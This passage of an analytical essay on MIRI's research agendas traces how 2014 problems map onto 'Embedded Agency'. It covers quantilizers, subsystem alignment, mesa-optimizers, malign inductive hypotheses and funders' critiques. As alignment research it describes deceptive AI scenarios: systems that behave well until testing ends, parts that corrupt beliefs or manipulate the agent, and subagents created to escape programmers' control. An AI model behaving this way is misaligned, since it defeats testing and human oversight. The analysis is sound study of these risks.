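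None of the eight areas corresponds directly to operator modeling or normative uncertainty. One of them, robust human imitation, may partly explain this. If a machine does what a trusted, informed person would do, it does not need a separate account of that person's preferences, or answers to moral questions that the person could not answer. MIRI accepted that such a machine would provide fewer of the benefits of advanced AI in exchange for milder failures.

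### Why the agenda stalled

Taylor, who officially led the project, later reported that progress had been slow. Taylor had developed some concrete ideas about ambiguity identification, but in retrospect they looked like a dead end. The researchers understood many of the other problems only slightly better than before, and still vaguely.

Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. The team had chosen problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, often because people manage something similar. Researchers working on logical uncertainty had started with a stronger intuition that their problem had a solution, and a clearer idea of what one would look like. It was not even clear that anyone could state the problem of environmental goals mathematically. Taylor also spent much of the period on other work, including logical induction.

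Another explanation is that MIRI did little work on the agenda because its key researchers left. Someone offered this as a third-hand impression in an online discussion, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed. He added that MIRI researchers still looked at the problems from time to time but mostly did not find them tractable enough to focus on heavily. Taylor's account does not mention departures. They may have ended any chance of a revival, but the first-hand statements suggest that the work was already in trouble.

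The problems had turned out to fail the 2014 agenda's test of tractability. This may be one reason Demski and Garrabrant left some of them out, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because they kept value learning and corrigibility, where MIRI had rated its own progress as poor.

### Quantilizers

The 2018 restatement does include an idea from mild optimization, the quantilizer, which Taylor had proposed in 2015. A quantilizer chooses at random among fairly good options instead of taking the one with the highest score. It is meant for cases where the score is only a proxy for what people want. *Another view of quantilizers*, an earlier online post, gives the example of a paperclip factory. Up to a point, a factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely large number is probably doing something the owner would hate.

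The designers begin with a trusted distribution, a way of picking options at random for which they are confident that the proxy's average error is at most *c*. They do not need to know which options the proxy gets wrong. The quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction *f* of the distribution and picks at random from what remains. In the worst case, all the error lies in the part it keeps, so

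$$\text{average overestimate} \leq \frac{c}{f}$$

Suppose the trusted distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely plans, and the proxy overestimates them by an average of 0.1 points, or 100 points in total. The more plans the quantilizer discards, the higher the average overestimate could be among the rest.

| Fraction kept (*f*) | Plans kept | Largest possible average overestimate (*c*/*f*) |
|---|---|---|
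| 100% | 1,000 | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 100 | 1 point |
| 1% | 10 | 10 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 points |

In the last row, the quantilizer has become an ordinary maximizer, which always takes the plan with the highest score. If that plan is bad and accounts for all 100 points of error, the maximizer will choose it, whereas a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it. Designers willing to accept an average overestimate of 2 points could set *f* to 0.1/2, or 5%, which keeps 50 plans.

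The bound is only as good as the trusted distribution. If one of the 1,000 plans would do a million points of damage that the proxy misses, *c* is at least 1,000. Keeping the top 1% then guarantees only that the average overestimate is at most 100,000 points. Demski and Garrabrant asked where trusted distributions would come from and how to estimate *c*. They also warned that designers could keep accepting more risk for results that look better, until the system suddenly fails.

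Demski and Garrabrant added these objections, the explanation of the bound, and their objection about successors to "Embedded Agency" in 2020. The first arXiv version had one short paragraph on quantilizers, under the extremal version of Goodhart's law. In it, they called the idea helpful but thought it might be possible to do better.

A quantilizer could partly serve the purpose of domesticity. If the trusted distribution consists mostly of ordinary plans, the system will rarely choose a drastic one, and nobody has to define impact or decide whether the system's memory counts as part of the world. However, nothing makes the system favor the less disruptive of two plans that both rank high enough to be chosen, and if drastic plans are common in the distribution, it will choose them often.

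A commenter on *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* later argued that impact measures treat a particularly bad symptom of Goodhart's law, while softer optimization treats the cause. The commenter quoted Demski's wish for something more like a theoretical solution to Goodhart's law, one that would find the best trade-off between alignment and capabilities. This preference may help explain why "Embedded Agency" included quantilizers but not impact measures.

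### Did the framing exclude these problems?

A poor fit with the theme of embedding does not seem to explain why Demski and Garrabrant left out the problems they did. They left out domesticity, which is hard partly because a machine's memory and hardware belong to the world it is supposed to leave alone. They also left out operator modeling, the only value learning problem whose 2014 statement used the word "embedded". They kept corrigibility, although it had a weaker connection with the theme.

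The framing does help explain why normative uncertainty is absent. Robust delegation starts with an agent that has goals and wants a successor to serve them, and whether those goals are right is not part of the problem. But normative uncertainty had been at the edge of the research from the beginning, since Soares and Fallenstein had already classed it as philosophical and largely set such questions aside.

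The division of work in 2016 better explains why "Embedded Agency" left out domesticity and ambiguity identification. When MIRI announced the machine learning agenda, it described its earlier research as focusing on agents "embedded in their environment" and assigned impact measures and ambiguity identification to the new agenda. Garrabrant's plan of March 2018 still put much of that work under "other", outside the four categories that became the subproblems of "Embedded Agency".

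The division between the two programmes was not strict. Informed oversight was one of the eight areas in the 2016 agenda and appeared again under robust delegation in 2018, and corrigibility was also in both. Demski and Garrabrant could have brought back impact measures too, especially once work on the machine learning agenda had slowed. So their choice of topics still mattered, even if they inherited most of the division.

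"Largely a refactoring" therefore describes the agent foundations work MIRI was still doing in 2017 better than it describes the whole 2014 agenda. Soares and Fallenstein had listed low impact as a possible safeguard in case a system's goals were wrong. Demski and Garrabrant offered no direct replacement for it, and MIRI's 2016 agenda, which did cover it, was no longer a major focus.

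## Subsystem alignment: the problem without a 2014 heading

Subsystem alignment is the only one of the four subproblems in "Embedded Agency" that does not correspond to a labelled problem in the 2014 agenda. It concerns threats from inside an agent. Demski and Garrabrant begin by observing that there is no single act of "thinking", so intelligence has to come from parts that are not themselves intelligent. An agent that cannot solve a problem directly has to divide it among such parts, and one of them may work towards something the agent does not want.

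In its March 2018 plan, MIRI gave three years of progress scores for each of the other subproblems, but for subsystem alignment it gave only a forecast of 2 out of 5 for 2018. The category was new, but Soares and Fallenstein may already have raised the problem in 2014.

### Subgoals, pointers and search

Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why someone might build an agent whose parts conflict. One is that hard tasks have subgoals. A system that builds houses might assign the stairs to a separate part. If that part's only goal is to build stairs, it may use up the timber meant for the roof or run a staircase through the kitchen. Its goal should be to build stairs that suit the house. But a part that knew everything about good houses would duplicate the whole system, so dividing the work would not help.

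The part therefore needs a simpler goal that points back to the main one, and imperfect pointers are another source of conflict. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent can get a part to do its job rather than just convince the rest of the agent that it is doing it. In their example, one part forms beliefs, and another acts and uses those beliefs to track its own success. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, corrupting the beliefs may be easier for it than improving the world. This resembles wireheading. For robust delegation, Demski and Garrabrant hoped for a successor that learns its maker's values. That remedy does not help here, because a part has to be simpler than the whole.

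In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (6 November 2018), Rohin Shah objected that a part with a narrow goal need not pursue it without limit. When writing a post, for example, Shah aims only to write a good one but does not recheck every word. A part could likewise have limited time, a limited set of actions or only ordinary methods. This is a good reply for cases where someone assigns the subgoal deliberately, which Demski and Garrabrant themselves think might not be very difficult.

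Demski and Garrabrant are more worried about optimizers that a search can produce by accident. People rely on search because it is easier to write a program that searches for a good translation system than to write one directly. The search will keep an accidental optimizer only if its goal is useful on the examples the search checks, but that goal need not be the original one. A search for a good pizza maker might find a system whose goals are kneading dough and chopping ingredients. Demski and Garrabrant expect such goals to resemble rules of thumb, because a solution that repeated the whole original search would be pointless.

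### Testing a program that prints 1s

Testing may not expose such a system, because a capable system could behave well only until testing is over, as in the adversarial version of Goodhart's law. Testers could repeatedly simulate the end of testing, but the system needs to misbehave only once, when it would do the most damage, and a good average score does not rule that out.

Demski and Garrabrant make the difficulty precise with a simple task. Someone wants a program that only prints 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. The tester cannot understand the code and can only watch its output. Short programs seem more trustworthy because they have less room for a hidden exception. The problem is to determine how many 1s a program of length *L* must print before the tester can be certain it will never print a 0.

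Let *W*<sub>*p*</sub> be the position of the first 0 that program *p* prints, or infinity if it never prints one. Let BB(*L*) be the largest finite *W*<sub>*p*</sub> among programs of length *L*. If the first BB(*L*) digits printed by a program of that length are all 1s, the program is safe forever, because every unsafe one would have printed a 0 by then. With one digit fewer, the unsafe program that takes longest to print a 0 would still have printed only 1s.

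This number grows extremely fast. Suppose a program prints nine 1s and then a 0. Replacing "9" with "9^9" in its code makes the program two characters longer, and it now prints 387,420,489 1s first. With "9^9^9", the number of 1s has more than 369 million digits. More sophisticated programs print far more 1s before the 0. BB is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

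The reason goes back to Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

1. Suppose there were a computable function *f* such that *f*(*L*) is always at least BB(*L*).
2. Take any program *M*. Write a program *p* that runs *M* one step at a time, prints a 1 after each step while *M* is still running, and prints a 0 if *M* stops.
3. Measure the length *L* of *p*, calculate *f*(*L*), and let *p* print that many digits.
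4. If a 0 has appeared, *M* stops. If not, *p* will never print one, so *M* never stops.
5. This method would work for every *M*, which contradicts Turing's proof. No such *f* exists.

A tester therefore cannot calculate a test length that is sufficient for programs of every size. The average test length over programs has no computable upper bound either. There are 2<sup>*L*</sup> programs of *L* bits, so even if all but the worst were easy to check, the average test would have to last at least BB(*L*)/2<sup>*L*</sup> digits. Multiplying a computable upper bound on that average by 2<sup>*L*</sup> would give a computable upper bound on BB(*L*), and no such bound exists.

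Demski and Garrabrant also consider restricting how much computation a program can do, since planning a betrayal takes time. But a program needs very little computation to wait, and making it slightly longer can let it wait for far more time.

None of this was in the 2018 text. *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* lists the discussion of time and length limits among the August 2020 additions. In May 2018, the online post *Open question* had already raised the related question of whether minimal circuits (the smallest that can do a given job) are free of "daemons", an older name for optimizers that arise inside a search.

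### Ordinary trained systems

The Busy Beaver argument is about being certain even about the worst possible program, and does not show how often a search would find an unsafe one. Suppose *L* is 20, so there are about a million programs, and only one is unsafe. If that program waits for 10<sup>24</sup> digits before it prints a 0, the average test has to last about 10<sup>18</sup> digits. Yet someone who picked a program at random, without testing, would get a safe one more than 99.999% of the time. Training does not pick programs at random, so the real risk could be much higher or lower, depending on how training works rather than on the Busy Beaver function.

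The argument also assumes that programs can have unlimited memory. A program with *n* bits of memory and no input can be in at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> different states. Once it returns to an earlier state, it repeats itself, so if it has printed 2<sup>*n*</sup> 1s, it will never print a 0. A tester can easily calculate this limit, which is 1,024 for 10 bits and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300 bits. Exhaustive testing of a large trained system is still hopeless, but only because of its size.

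Testers also don't have to treat a system as a black box. Demski and Garrabrant list transparency among the open problems of subsystem alignment and concede that their example would be easy if the tester could read the code.

In a comment on the 2018 instalment, nostalgebraist made a more practical objection. The machine learning models that nostalgebraist built at work could have goals slightly different from the intended ones, but the damage was usually easy to limit. One model only chose which items to show a user, so not much could go wrong even if a superhuman system replaced it, as long as the new system could still only choose items. This argument is convincing for a part with a narrow job, but less reassuring for a system that can run its own code or send messages.

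David Manheim replied, correctly, that an agent cannot give a part its full goal, whether the part is clever or stupid. But a stupid part with the wrong goal is an ordinary engineering fault, and engineers can already handle many of those. The distinctive danger in subsystem alignment is that the part might be clever enough to get around the safeguards.

### Traces in the 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein mentioned subagents when they discussed error tolerance. They warned that a superintelligent system could acquire hardware, alter its software and "create subagents", leaving its programmers with doubtful control over it. These subagents are a means for the system to escape its programmers, whereas in subsystem alignment the agent itself can lose control of what it has created.

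"Corrigibility", one of the agenda's supporting papers, came closer, since it required a system to pass on its shutdown behaviour to any subsystem it creates. This requirement covers subsystems that the system builds deliberately, but not an optimizer that it produces by accident while running a search.

Two other passages in the agenda come close to the accidental case. One describes Bird and Layzell's evolved radio, which a search produced unexpectedly. The radio relied on something the designers had left out of their picture of the circuit, but it had no goal of its own and did not try to deceive anyone.

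The other passage is about natural selection and contraceptives. Later writers used the same example to show that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with different goals. Soares and Fallenstein concluded instead that a system's makers must explicitly construct it to pursue their goals. They did not ask what happens if a search produces the system and nobody explicitly constructs its goals.

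None of the eight problems under reliable agent design is about keeping a search from producing an optimizer. Subsystem alignment arguably belonged under that heading anyway, because an agent with a hostile part would not reliably pursue the goals it was given, but the heading is broad enough to include almost any way for an agent to go wrong.

### Daemons

The idea was older than the agenda. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted to an online discussion in December 2003. It became a named problem in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, an article by Yudkowsky that MIRI's bibliography dates to 2016. The article explains that optimizing a system hard enough can turn it into an optimizer, or even an intelligence. For example, natural selection optimized DNA until some of it produced brains. At first the brains pursued goals that correlated well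 with reproduction, but the correlation became unreliable after people began to create and share ideas and their abilities grew rapidly.

The article's imaginary AI optimizes one of its internal systems so heavily that a daemon takes over. The daemon wants more of something that used to go together with the amount of available computer memory. Arbital proposes that at least one of four conditions should hold wherever an AI applies optimization:

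- the optimization is too weak to create a daemon, and people can know this reliably;
- the range of possible solutions is too limited to contain a daemon, however hard the AI searches;
- the AI understands the danger well enough to avoid creating separate reasoners;
- the AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties, including its shutdown button.

The last condition extends the requirement from the corrigibility paper. The first two are about the search itself and have no counterpart in the agenda. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts about daemons in February 2017, one on whether daemons are a problem even for ideal agents.

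### Malign hypotheses

MIRI's March 2018 plan placed the problem of benign induction under subsystem alignment. The problem arose from an argument Paul Christiano made in 2016 about Solomonoff's predictor, which considers every program, including programs that simulate entire universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes and guess that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff's method to make an important decision. They could then make their universe's output match the data that person is collecting until the crucial moment, when they would switch it to a false prediction that serves their purposes.

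A program like this could get more weight than an honest one, which has to describe the world and also specify which of its data streams the predictor receives. The beings can reason that the streams that matter are those people would feed to such a predictor, and target them directly, a shortcut that Solomonoff's method cannot take.

If the shortcut makes the beings' program 10 bits shorter than the honest program, the beings' program has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight. Both have matched all the data so far, so if no other program matters, the predictor gives the false prediction a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%.

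*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, an online post that grew out of conversations with Christiano, Garrabrant and Andrew Critch, considers possible fixes. In its example, a person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room, and people outside use a predictor to learn their answer in advance. A naturalized predictor, one that accounts for its own place in the world, might remove the beings' advantage.

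But aliens in our own universe could build many copies of the predictor and feed them the same data, followed by a manipulative message. If most of the predictors that receive this data belong to aliens, a predictor that reasons correctly about its own position should predict the aliens' message. The aliens would not need simulations, because they could run real planets as zoos.

One repair would be to give more weight to predictors with more influence over the universe, which would favour the real Earth over a zoo. But the designers would then have to know which parts of the universe matter before the predictor had learned anything. Another repair would be to penalize programs that need a lot of computation, since modelling one person should take less computation than modelling a galaxy of aliens. According to the post, however, a malign program might only reason abstractly about the aliens.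 A commenter doubted this and asked how the program could know which message to output without simulating them.

The scenario is far-fetched and depends on a predictor that nobody could build, but it helps separate the problems of 2014 from those of 2018. Solving naturalized induction, the first problem in the 2014 agenda, would not make induction benign, and might even make the attack with copied predictors possible. Benign induction is therefore at least partly a new problem.

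### Robustness to scale

The last idea behind subsystem alignment came from *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018), published on 21 February 2018. It distinguished three ways a safety proposal can depend on how capable a system is, and Demski and Garrabrant later used all three in their chapter.

| Type | What it requires | How a design can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up | The system still behaves well when it gets better at optimizing | It maximizes a flawed measure more completely |
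| Scaling down | The system is still safe when it is less capable | It is safe only if it learns human values very precisely |
| Relative scale | The system does not depend on its parts being equally capable | One part outgrows another that was meant to check it |

Relative scale matters most for subsystem alignment. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data, such as pictures, and another tries to detect it. Each improves by competing with the other. If one becomes too strong, the other no longer gets a useful signal to learn from, and training can fail.

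When a reader asked how the part that forms an agent's beliefs could be too strong, Garrabrant replied that it might manipulate the rest of the agent to gain more control. It might then destroy anything surprising to make its predictions more accurate. He called this scenario "pretty unrealistic" and thought an agent was much more likely to go wrong in some random direction than through a part its programmers had deliberately included.

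### What the word "mesa-optimizer" added

The 2018 instalment already covered subgoals, pointers, search and the comparison with evolution, but it did not use the vocabulary of mesa-optimizers, which *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced. Garrabrant was one of that paper's five authors, and he and Demski had earlier cited a draft of it as "The Inner Alignment Problem", so the two texts developed partly side by side.

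Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. They took "mesa" from a Greek word and use it as the opposite of "meta". Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-optimizer's objective to the training objective.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates a failure of inner alignment with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach the door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second goal will skilfully go to the wrong place.

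Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the word "daemon" because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and made the problem sound too human. They warn that a mesa-optimizer is a whole neural network that carries out a search, not a "subsystem" or "subagent" hidden inside one. Their terms also changed the picture of the problem from an agent like Emmy with a rival inside her to a training process and the system it produces.

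The definitions differ as well. For Hubinger and colleagues, an optimizer must search through options using an explicitly represented objective. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it doesn't search. Demski and Garrabrant adopted the new word in 2020 with a looser definition, which covers any algorithm that can be naturally interpreted as working hard to find something with a high score. A reader of only the current version of "Embedded Agency" could therefore think that the 2018 text covered machine learning more than it did.

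Both groups cite evolution as evidence that the danger is real. In the online version of its chapter, MIRI concedes that one can regard evolution as an optimizer of many things, or of nothing, and Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. Evolution shows that a search can produce minds with goals of their own, but not how likely machine training is to do the same. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that the machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. AI systems have become much more capable since then, so that judgement is little evidence about current systems.

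### Did the older theme imply the problem?

A defender of the repackaging view could reply that the theme of the 2014 agenda already implied subsystem alignment. Soares and Fallenstein described an agent "embedded within and computed by" its world, and such an agent must have parts. If those parts can work against each other, the problem follows, and Demski and Garrabrant only spelled it out.

This reply is partly convincing for the parts that an agent creates on purpose, a case the corrigibility paper had already considered, but it fails for parts that arise by accident. Having parts is not enough to create the danger, since none of the parts of a pocket calculator has a goal. The danger also requires a powerful search through possibilities that include other optimizers, and the definition of an embedded agent does not require it to solve problems this way.

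The problem can also arise without embedding. The argument about malign hypotheses was first made about Solomonoff's predictor, which stands outside the world it predicts, as Alexei does. If the programs it runs count as its "parts", then having parts no longer distinguishes an embedded agent from a dualistic one, which weakens Demski and Garrabrant's link between the fourth complication and the fourth subproblem.

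Subsystem alignment was therefore a new problem for the agenda, although the idea behind it was more than a decade old. It also limits what solving the old problems would achieve. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a mesa-optimizer could go wrong even if its makers specified their values perfectly, because the situations it meets in the world will differ from those in training. Soares and Fallenstein had treated specifying the right goals and building a system that pursues them as separate challenges, but they had not considered that the way the system is built might give it other goals.

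## The changed reason for the research, and whether old objections still apply

A change of motive could alter the research even where the problems stayed the same, because it affects what counts as progress and which criticisms matter. Soares and Fallenstein justified their problems as preparation for building safe systems. By 2018, critics had argued that this preparation was unlikely to help. Demski and Garrabrant presented their problems as an intellectual puzzle. If the criticisms do not apply to the later text, the justification for the work has changed.

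### Theory before application

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that theory has often come before application and often after it, but argued that it has to come first where mistakes can cost lives. In the retitled agenda, they added that they expected the work to make safe design easier whether smarter-than-human systems were ten years away or a hundred.

An early reader, commenting online on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines existed. The reader thought safety and capability would have to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was a great help in thinking about safety.

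*MIRI's Approach*, an essay MIRI published between the two documents, makes a more careful claim. It says researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any formal understanding of probability, but would have lacked the tools to understand the systems they had built. On this account, theory can come after capable systems, but it must come before anyone can be confident in them. The reader's objection is weaker against this version, since theorists could learn from prototypes and still finish before anyone had to rely on the resulting systems.

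### Curiosity as a working method

Demski and Garrabrant explained their reasons in a short closing post, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*. They said that most people who worked on these problems did so because of the risk from AI, and they did not disown that motive. In their view, researchers who build general AI should be able to understand their systems and be confident about how they will behave. They considered dualistic models a poor guide, and a worse one as systems get smarter. They chose not to go into the long arguments about which insights developers will need.

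Demski and Garrabrant worried that the basic concepts of agency are wrong, because they stop working when the agent is part of its world. Developers who still relied on those concepts would be in a bad position, and ordinary AI research might never correct them, since it could produce capable systems without that understanding, as evolution produced human brains. Demski and Garrabrant also wanted to keep readers from assuming that the research was meant to prevent a specific accident. They did not expect a real system to cause harm by being "too Bayesian", and they certainly did not expect anyone to write one in second-order logic.

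Curiosity is therefore a way of doing the research, not the "ultimate reason" for it. A curious person is more likely to go back and check a shaky premise than someone who needs a result for a practical purpose and may accept the premise to reach a conclusion sooner.

In a comment under the first instalment of Embedded Agency, Garrabrant explained the method by comparing agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. Engineers start from a plan for a safe system, look for what is wrong with it and fix that. Garrabrant wanted to keep adding to what researchers understand until the main problem looked easier. He borrowed an illustration from Evan Hubinger, to whom he had once given a puzzle about guiding simple robots through an arbitrary maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and tried to break them, whereas Garrabrant tended to prove everything he could about the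 robots until he found that he had proved a solution.

Garrabrant thought this kind of research was more likely to help if advanced AI was a long way off, partly because the research is the start of a long process. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had expected their work to help on any timescale. The two views are compatible, but Garrabrant was more open about how much the work's value depends on having enough time.

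### Aiming a rocket without calculus

Yudkowsky defended the same method in October 2018 in a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which Soares recommended the following month as an illustration of MIRI's approach. It is set in a world where people have aircraft but have not discovered calculus or Newton's physics. Beth, of the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso thinks pilots can steer as they go and doesn't see why her institute studies cannonballs.

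Beth's cannonball problem is to find a speed at which a ball fired from an ideal cannon would circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. This is easy with Newton's physics. A falling object drops about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over about 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired horizontally at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore falls just as fast as the ground curves away, and never lands. A person who could not solve this problem would have little hope of planning a trip to the Moon, even though nobody would travel there by cannon.

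The cannonball stands for the tiling agents of 2013, which approve successors like themselves. Another of Beth's problems, "logical undiscreteness", turns out to be calculus and stands for logical uncertainty. She keeps telling Alfonso that her mathematics is less directly connected to the design of a rocket than he assumes. She is trying to raise the chance of success from roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%.

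Yudkowsky's dialogue explains well why someone might study a problem that no engineer will ever face. It is less convincing as an argument that AI needs such research, because readers already know that Beth is right about rockets, but they don't know whether there is a theory of agency to be found, as there was for Newton. Some readers also complained that Alfonso could simply launch rockets and learn from the failures. The dialogue doesn't explain why AI developers might get no second chance, so readers have to go back to the older argument that a single mistake could be catastrophic.

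An early draft of the dialogue already existed by 2015, when someone at MIRI tried to turn it into an essay. The idea that work on these problems is meant to improve understanding, rather than to prepare for particular accidents, therefore predates the 2018 restatement.

### A funder's estimate

The most detailed criticism of the earlier case came in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who led the work on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that had funded MIRI. Dewey discussed only reliable agent design, not the whole agenda. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down why MIRI thought this research was so important, and he settled on a simple version:

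1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and people will be unable to intervene in some systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Developers who have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes in designing one.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Developers therefore need such an account first.

Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, mostly for MIRI's reasons, but he doubted that better replacements would help engineers. As he understood it, MIRI wanted a complete set of principles for each aspect of reasoning, and he had found no case where such a complete description had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. AIXI was the closest example, and it had served only as inspiration. A finished theory might also require too many resources to apply, or describe reasoning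 in terms that did not fit the systems people built.

Dewey was also struck by how few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews were mostly unfavourable. Corrigibility and value specification, from the other two headings of the agenda, had attracted much more interest. Dewey treated the lack of support as evidence against the work, but not proof, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance in philosophy.

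Given these doubts, Dewey saw about a 20% chance that mature research on reliable agent design would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because other research might make the agent design research unnecessary. So even if the theory did apply to real systems, he thought it about as likely as not that it would add little.

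Dewey's alternative, taken largely from Paul Christiano, was to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano had argued that such a system would not need a perfect model of human judgement, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. A system that was roughly right would ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and its remaining errors would shrink over time. Dewey also expected some of the problems caused by poor understanding to appear first in weaker systems, where researchers could notice them. He conceded that a system that hid its intentions until it was powerful would give no such warning.

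Dewey still wanted some of this research to continue for a 10% chance that it would be very useful, especially as few others would pay for it. He thought MIRI was about the right size.

### Soares's reply

Soares called Dewey's summary decent but rewrote its third step. He worried about an early decision that looks minor and makes everything built on it hard to align. He did not think that any small bug would cause a catastrophe. He expected that a project with a serious flaw would most likely fail to produce general AI at all, or would produce a system that was obviously misaligned and that its makers did not know how to fix.

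His example was the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the beginning. A program that copies text without checking its length can therefore write past the space reserved for the copy and overwrite other data. Attackers were still exploiting this decades later.

Soares also denied that each problem corresponded to a particular failure. MIRI had a list of dangers in mind, such as systems that learn to mislead their programmers. But it studied logical uncertainty because any realistic reasoner will have to deal with it, and because people who understand how a system reasons are better placed to prevent many of those dangers. Demski and Garrabrant made almost exactly the same point a year later, when they wrote about not drawing direct lines between problems and failures.

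On the lack of practical successes, Soares suggested that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as searching a tree of possible actions and preferring simple explanations. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent, since it helps machine learning researchers justify and choose their methods. Bayesian probability is a fair example of basic theory that proved useful, but it only partly answers Dewey's objection. Dewey was asking whether a complete account of an ideal agent had ever helped anyone, whereas engineers use parts of probability theory as a tool.

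### Four arguments for the same research

Dewey and Soares had some trouble identifying what they disagreed about, as did others. Issa Rice (2020) tried to separate the arguments for highly reliable agent design (HRAD) in a post called *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*. Rice and Manheim developed the post into their 2022 paper, which distinguishes four arguments.

| Argument | What the research would provide | A main objection |
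|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful insights, with no claim that it matters most | It might speed up AI development |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without a finished theory | Vague concepts may be too far removed from real systems to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from scratch | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory |
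| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do | The same, with a harder target |

The first argument is modest, but according to Rice and Manheim, people who make any of the other three also claim that this is the most important kind of safety research and that alignment will fail without it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made the argument from prediction, although some critics seemed to think MIRI did. A MIRI staff member commented on Rice's original post that deconfusion and precise specification both sounded approximately right.

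They combine the three stronger arguments into one logical formula. With letters for its parts, the research deserves priority if

$$M \land L \land \bigl(D \lor (E \land U) \lor R\bigr)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". *M* is the claim that AI safety matters, and *L* that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. *D* is the claim that even an imprecise theory of rationality would help. *E* is the claim that researchers can find a precise theory, and *U* that they could use it to align AI. *R* is the claim that they can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

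If a critic proves that no precise theory of rationality exists, then *E* and *R* are false, but the formula can still be true because *D* may be true. *L* stands outside the large brackets, so if ordinary machine learning research is going to solve the problem, the claim to priority fails whichever of the three arguments one prefers.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked for a formal understanding close to precise specification, although they did not say that engineers would build a system directly from the theory. "Embedded Curiosities" gives deconfusion as the only reason for the research. In the formula, the case for the research moved from *E* and *U* to *D*.

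### The objections applied to the 2018 text

Some of the older objections therefore no longer have a target in the 2018 text, while others are unaffected.

| Objection | Does it apply in 2018? |
|---|---|
| The problems do not resemble any likely accident | Answered: they are not meant to |
| No complete theory of an agent has helped with a real AI system | Mostly avoided: the text does not promise one |
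| A complete theory would be too costly to apply | Avoided, for the same reason |
| Safety theory cannot mature before capable systems exist | Partly: the text still wants better concepts in time for those systems |
| Few AI researchers find the work promising | Yes |
| Other safety research may make it unnecessary | Yes |
| The results might speed up AI development | Yes |

The objection about accidents is the only one that Demski and Garrabrant answer, and Soares had already answered it. They avoid the two objections about complete theories by claiming less, which is legitimate if they believed only the smaller claim all along. In a 2018 remark that Rice and Manheim quote, Demski denied that there is a "true rationality" to be found, but thought that safety work looked fairly hopeless while researchers were so confused. By 2020, however, Demski expected that people would eventually be able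 to build agents from the ground up. Demski, at least, was therefore still willing to defend the stronger claim, and the old objections apply to that claim.

The smaller claim is also harder to test. Dewey had proposed testing the larger one by checking whether some early results already describe current systems, as they should if theories of this kind are going to describe advanced AI. It is less clear what would count against the smaller claim, that researchers are becoming less confused. Soares admitted in November 2018 that outsiders had to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from practical demonstrations. His best example of progress was logical induction, since nobody could have written down any theory of that kind a few years earlier. That is real evidence of better understanding, but not evidence that the understanding will make an AI system safer.

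Deconfusion also faces an objection that applied less directly to the older case. Rohin Shah argued that a theory of ideal agents has to be carried over to machine learning, and then to general AI, before it affects anything, and that some of its assumptions may fail at each stage. Physics is exact enough to hold up through several such steps, but an imprecise theory might hold up through only one. If Shah is right, dropping the promise of a precise theory also removes the best reason to expect the research to have any practical effect.

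According to Rice and Manheim, Richard Ngo objects that other fields can also reduce confusion about minds. Cognitive psychology or experiments on machine learning systems might do so. In 2014, the choice of mathematics needed little defence, since Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal statement of the problem. If the aim is only to think more clearly, however, someone has to explain why logic and decision theory are the best place to start. Demski and Garrabrant give part of an answer by identifying places where existing mathematics fails for embedded agents, but they do not compare their method with the alternatives.

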